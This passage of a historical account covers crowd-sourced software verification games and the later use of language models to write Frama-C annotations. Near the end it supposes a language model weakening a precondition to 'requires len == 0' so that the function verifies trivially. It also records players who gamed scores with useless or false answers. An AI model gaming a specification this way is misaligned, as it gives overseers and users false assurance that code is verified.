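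DARPA's 2013 hypothesis compared players with specialists working by hand. The Nexus-SS test came closest to examining it, but left out the cost of the crowd. The Mechanical Turk trial compared two crowds. From this trial, Charles River recommended that future projects start with paid tasks and add a game later if they wanted people to continue without pay.

Charles River shut down the portal's servers at the end of November 2015 and left a small website in their place. The site linked to games that BBN, the University of Washington and SRI hosted themselves, but not to Monster Proof.

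## After the games, 2016 to 2026: later assessments and the forecasts of 2014 and 2015

SRI International published its results for Binary Fission, the successor to Xylem, a few months after the portal closed. Its final report, *Crowd-Sourced Help with Emergent Knowledge for Optimized Formal Verification (CHEKOFV)* (2016), explains why the team expected people to help. Programs that learn invariants from recorded data often fit the data too closely, tend to produce clumsy formulas, and can express only certain kinds of pattern. The team expected a crowd to give more varied answers and more general, readable formulas. In the abstract, the team claims more boldly that the games "provide formal verification proofs a machine analyzing the code cannot".

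### Binary Fission on 173 lines of C

*Crowdsourcing Program Preconditions via a Classification Game*, presented by Fava, Shapiro and colleagues in May 2016, reports the main published test. It used TCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance program written at Siemens in 1993, which has 173 lines of C and no loops. Players had to find preconditions for seven of its functions. If a precondition is true when the function starts, the program is certain to obey its safety rules, such as never advising a pilot to descend when that would leave too little separation.

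The team ran TCAS on many inputs and recorded the variables at the start of each function. A state counted as good if the rest of the run obeyed the rules, and as bad if it did not. Daikon, an existing program that searches recorded values for patterns, supplied several hundred simple conditions, which became the game's filters. Players applied these one after another, up to five levels deep, to separate good states from bad. If the states that passed filter P and failed filter Q were all good, the candidate precondition was "P and not Q". An automatic tool called CBMC then searched for any input that satisfied the candidate but broke a rule, and accepted the candidate if it found none.

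Nearly 1,000 players produced about 3,000 solutions, from which the software extracted 3,108 candidate preconditions. CBMC accepted 191 of them, or 6%. The team also used states it had not shown to players to measure how many good states the accepted preconditions covered.

| Function | Candidates | Accepted | New good states covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIM | 422 | 45 | 53.7% |
| alt_sep_test | 462 | 103 | 21.2% |
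| Inhibit_Biased_Climb | 262 | 7 | 20.0% |
| Non_Crossing_Biased_Climb | 360 | 14 | 20.3% |
| Non_Crossing_Biased_Descend | 398 | 16 | 36.6% |
| Own_Above_Threat | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Own_Below_Threat | 704 | 6 | 0% |

Fava and colleagues report success on six of the seven functions, but five is a fairer count because the preconditions for Own_Below_Threat covered none of the good states in the test. Even so, the players did better than DTInv, a program that also learns by separating good states from bad. None of DTInv's candidates passed CBMC's check. They relied on exact numerical cut-offs that fitted the recorded states but did not hold in general.

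The comparison favoured the players in two ways. They could use Daikon's conditions, whereas DTInv had to build its own, and the five-level limit kept them from fitting the data too closely. The team also gave a simple search program the players' filters and the same limit, and its solution for one function covered only 21 good states. But that program did not use the game's scoring rule, which rewarded players for isolating good states early, and the crowd had made thousands of attempts. A program with the same rule and as many attempts would have better tested whether the task needed people.

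The players' formulas were shorter than DTInv's but not always easy to read. The best precondition for Non_Crossing_Biased_Descend requires that the other aircraft is *not* higher than the pilot's own, but Fava and colleagues write in their explanation of it that the other aircraft is higher.

TCAS was also far smaller than the software CSFV was meant to verify. SRI International had planned to start with BIND (about 650,000 lines) and move on to the Linux kernel (about 18 million). SRI counted 3,314 loops in BIND's libraries alone, while TCAS has none. CBMC could probably have checked the safety rules of such a small program without any preconditions from players. The experiment is good evidence that untrained people can find true and fairly general preconditions, but it does not support the claim in SRI's abstract about what machines cannot do.

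### Puzzles from a solver that was stuck

DARPA's original idea was to use people where an automatic tool had stopped making progress. In *Abduction by Non-Experts* (2017), Bjørner, Jovanović and colleagues tested this more directly than most of the games had. They ran automatic solvers on more than 400 verification problems and kept the 219 that the solvers did not finish within ten seconds. Each puzzle showed a few of the logical conditions from one problem, and the user had to supply a formula that made them all true. A tool checked the answer immediately.

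The website was built for people who knew logic and was not designed as a game. The researchers invited friends and colleagues, and 58 people tried it. They submitted 699 correct answers, but these led to a solution for only one of the 219 problems, a standard exercise about even and odd numbers. Two accounts solved 354 puzzles between them, often entering complicated formulas within seconds. Bjørner and colleagues assumed that the owners of these accounts had connected an automatic solver to the site.

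Most of the other correct answers pointed in the right direction, but the puzzle had not let the user change enough of the problem. Some users complained that they could see which condition was missing or which other part needed editing, but could not make the change. In StormBound, too, an answer could solve a level without completing a proof. The same problem arose in this later case even though the users knew logic and got immediate feedback, which suggests that dividing a proof into small puzzles was itself a large part of the difficulty.

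### Loop invariants, with and without the code

In 2018, Dimitar Bounov and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, published InvGame, another game for finding loop invariants. Players saw rows of numbers, one row for each pass through a hidden loop, and typed formulas that were true of every row. UC San Diego's *PB Proof Games* reports that workers recruited on Mechanical Turk solved verification tasks that the best automatic tools could not. Bounov writes in *Toward Gamification and Crowdsourcing of Software Verification* that the game required only high-school algebra.

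Walter, Boskin and colleagues (2019), in *Gamification of Loop-Invariant Discovery from Code*, argued that hiding the code was a mistake. One of their examples is a program that multiplies n by m through repeated addition. It starts with `res` and `cnt` at 0. While `cnt` is less than m, it adds n to `res` and 1 to `cnt`. Two invariants are enough to prove that the result is correct:

res = n × cnt and cnt ≤ m.

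The loop stops only when cnt ≥ m. Together with the second invariant, this means cnt = m, so res = n × m.

A player who sees only the numbers from a run with n = 6 may propose that n is always 6. This is true of every row but useless, because n is an input that can take other values. A player can also enter cnt ≥ −2, then cnt ≥ −1, then cnt ≥ 0, and earn points each time because each statement is stronger than the one before. StormBound's players had also earned high scores with useless answers.

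Walter and colleagues built a game that shows the code and the property to be proved. It responds to an incomplete answer with a counterexample, values that fit everything the player has stated so far but violate the property. For example, if the player has entered only res = n × cnt, the game might show n = 2, m = 3, cnt = 4 and res = 8. The loop would have stopped, but the result should be 6. To rule this out, the player has to state that cnt cannot exceed m.

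The researchers recruited 300 people on Mechanical Turk, asked for programming experience, and assigned them at random to this game or to a version of InvGame. They paid each person $2 plus 80 cents per completed level. Players who saw the code proved 11 of the 12 test programs. Those who saw only numbers proved seven, and two more when the researchers combined different players' answers. Ten of the programs came from the InvGame study, which had found that leading automatic tools could not solve them. Players who saw the code proved nine of these. All were tiny, with a single loop and simple arithmetic.

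The advantage of showing the code is partly due to differences in who stayed. Only 16% of the people assigned to the code version completed at least one level, compared with 52% for the other version, and the analysis excluded everyone else. Those who remained in the code version reported more programming skill. Among people who rated themselves intermediate or better, the code version still gave significantly better results, but among novices it made no clear difference. So the game seems to help programmers who have no training in verification, a much smaller group than the general public CSFV set out to recruit.

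Walter, Cooper and Manolios (2021) describe the software that checks the players' proposals. They report that within an hour, including setup and a tutorial, players can prove properties that fully automatic tools cannot.

### Language models in the players' place

Daikon could do StormBound's basic task before StormBound existed, which fits Tomb's remark that automated techniques could probably have found most of the players' assertions. SRI International listed Daikon in a survey of existing techniques early in the project, and Michael Ernst, who led the University of Washington's team, was first author on one of the main Daikon papers. In Binary Fission, players only chose and combined conditions that Daikon had generated.

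Walter and colleagues saw in 2019 that a machine could also take over the remaining human role. Because their software checked every proposal, they wrote, "nothing an AI agent proposes can lead to unsoundness", meaning a bad suggestion could not produce a false proof. An agent that was usually wrong would still be useful if it occasionally found a good invariant.

By 2026, several research teams were using language models in this way with Frama-C, the tool that had received StormBound's annotations. Frama-C reads annotations in a language called ACSL. For the invented function `clear_start`, a suitable set would be:

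```c
/*@ requires 0 <= len <= size;
    requires \valid(a + (0 .. size - 1));
    assigns a[0 .. len - 1]; */
void clear_start(char *a, int size, int len)
{
    /*@ loop invariant 0 <= i <= len;
        loop assigns i, a[0 .. len - 1];
        loop variant len - i; */
    for (int i = 0; i < len; i++)
        a[i] = 0;
}
```

The `requires` lines are preconditions. Every caller must pass a `len` between 0 and `size`, and an array that has `size` cells. The `assigns` line is a frame condition, which limits the memory the function may change. The loop invariant allows `i` to equal `len` because `i` reaches that value after the last pass. The loop variant is a number that shrinks on every pass, which proves the loop ends.

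*From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) explains that Frama-C uses the code and its annotations to generate logical conditions, then passes them to automatic provers such as Alt-Ergo and Z3. If the provers succeed, the code meets its annotations, whoever or whatever wrote them.

Researchers have divided the work of writing annotations in different ways. *AutoACSL* (2026) combines a language model with automatic analysis of the code's structure, and tests the resulting annotations on 604 C programs. Most are standard benchmarks of tasks such as arithmetic and array handling. From one set, the researchers left out programs that call functions whose code is missing, because nobody can fully verify a program without knowing what those functions do. *AutoFraming* (2026) uses language models specifically for frame conditions.

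*Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (2026) compared five ways of generating annotations, some using language models and others using fixed rules. The rule-based methods, including a Frama-C component that adds checks for runtime errors, more reliably produced annotations that the provers could confirm. The language models were less consistent but wrote a broader range of annotations. The study appeared in February, and models have improved quickly since. Its measure also favours simple annotations, which may be easy to prove but contribute little. StormBound's count of valid assertions had the same weakness.

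An automatic check protects against false annotations, but not against a badly chosen specification. If a language model replaced the first line above with `requires len == 0`, Frama-C could still prove the function safe, because the loop would never run. The mistake would appear only when Frama-C checked a caller that passed a larger `len`. People find such shortcuts too. Bjørner and colleagues noticed that one of the first things their users tried was to answer "false", since anything follows from a false assumption. CSFV was less exposed to this problem because the teams, not the players, chose the properties to prove. When a language model writes both the code and the specification, somebody still has to confirm that the specification matches what the user wanted.

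Much of the work that went into the games is unnecessary with a language model. The model needs no story or scoring system, and there are no players who might quit during the tutorial or because a result takes days. It can also read the code and the property directly, which StormBound's players could not do. Organisations with secret code still have to decide which models may have access to it, but they do not have to disguise the code as a puzzle.

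### What became of the two forecasts

In the 2014 interview, Muehlhauser asked Tomb how general crowd-sourced verification might be in five to ten years. Tomb called his answer "very speculative". He began with interactive theorem provers such as ACL2, Coq, Isabelle and PVS, in which a person constructs a proof and a computer checks it. These tools had made some very large proofs possible, but using them on realistic software took a lot of time and rare expertise. The design for StormBound's successor borrowed from these provers.

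Tomb saw several possible results within a decade. One was a very different interface that would make expert users of these provers more efficient. A "more exciting" one was a system that would let non-experts attempt essentially any mathematical theorem by recognising patterns and applying a few simple rules. He said the main unknown was whether players without a mathematical background could develop the necessary intuition. However, proofs of basic security properties are often much less intricate than those mathematicians work on.

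None of the games described here let non-experts attempt theorems in general by May 2024, when Tomb's ten years ended. The game by Walter and colleagues came closest. Its checking software uses a descendant of ACL2, and its players never see a proof, but it covers only invariants for small loops and works best for people who can already program. Tomb was also right that the results would extend beyond security properties, since the later games were used to prove that programs calculated the correct result.

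Language models have since provided much of what Tomb hoped for. People with no mathematical training can ask a model to prove a theorem and have a theorem prover check the proof, and experts can use the same models to draft proofs. But the model finds the steps, so the user no longer needs the intuition that Tomb was unsure players could develop.

The second forecast, made by Cammarata and Tomb in the 2015 paper by Dean and colleagues, was more commercial. They wrote that "utilitainment", their word for entertainment that produces useful work, was "here to stay". They saw the games as the unsteady beginnings of an industry in which a cheap and plentiful crowd would do work that normally requires scarce, expensive experts. With continued effort, they believed, game-based work on problems that need human intuition "could be a viable industry within the next 10 years".

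By August 2025, no such industry had grown out of these games in software verification. The later games were research prototypes, and both InvGame and the game that showed its code were tested on paid workers, consistent with Charles River Analytics' finding that payment worked better than play. The forecast also covered other fields, so the result in verification does not settle it completely. But the forecast depended on a steady supply of problems that people solve better than machines, and each improvement in automatic verification tools reduced that supply, starting with the easiest problems, which new players needed to learn.
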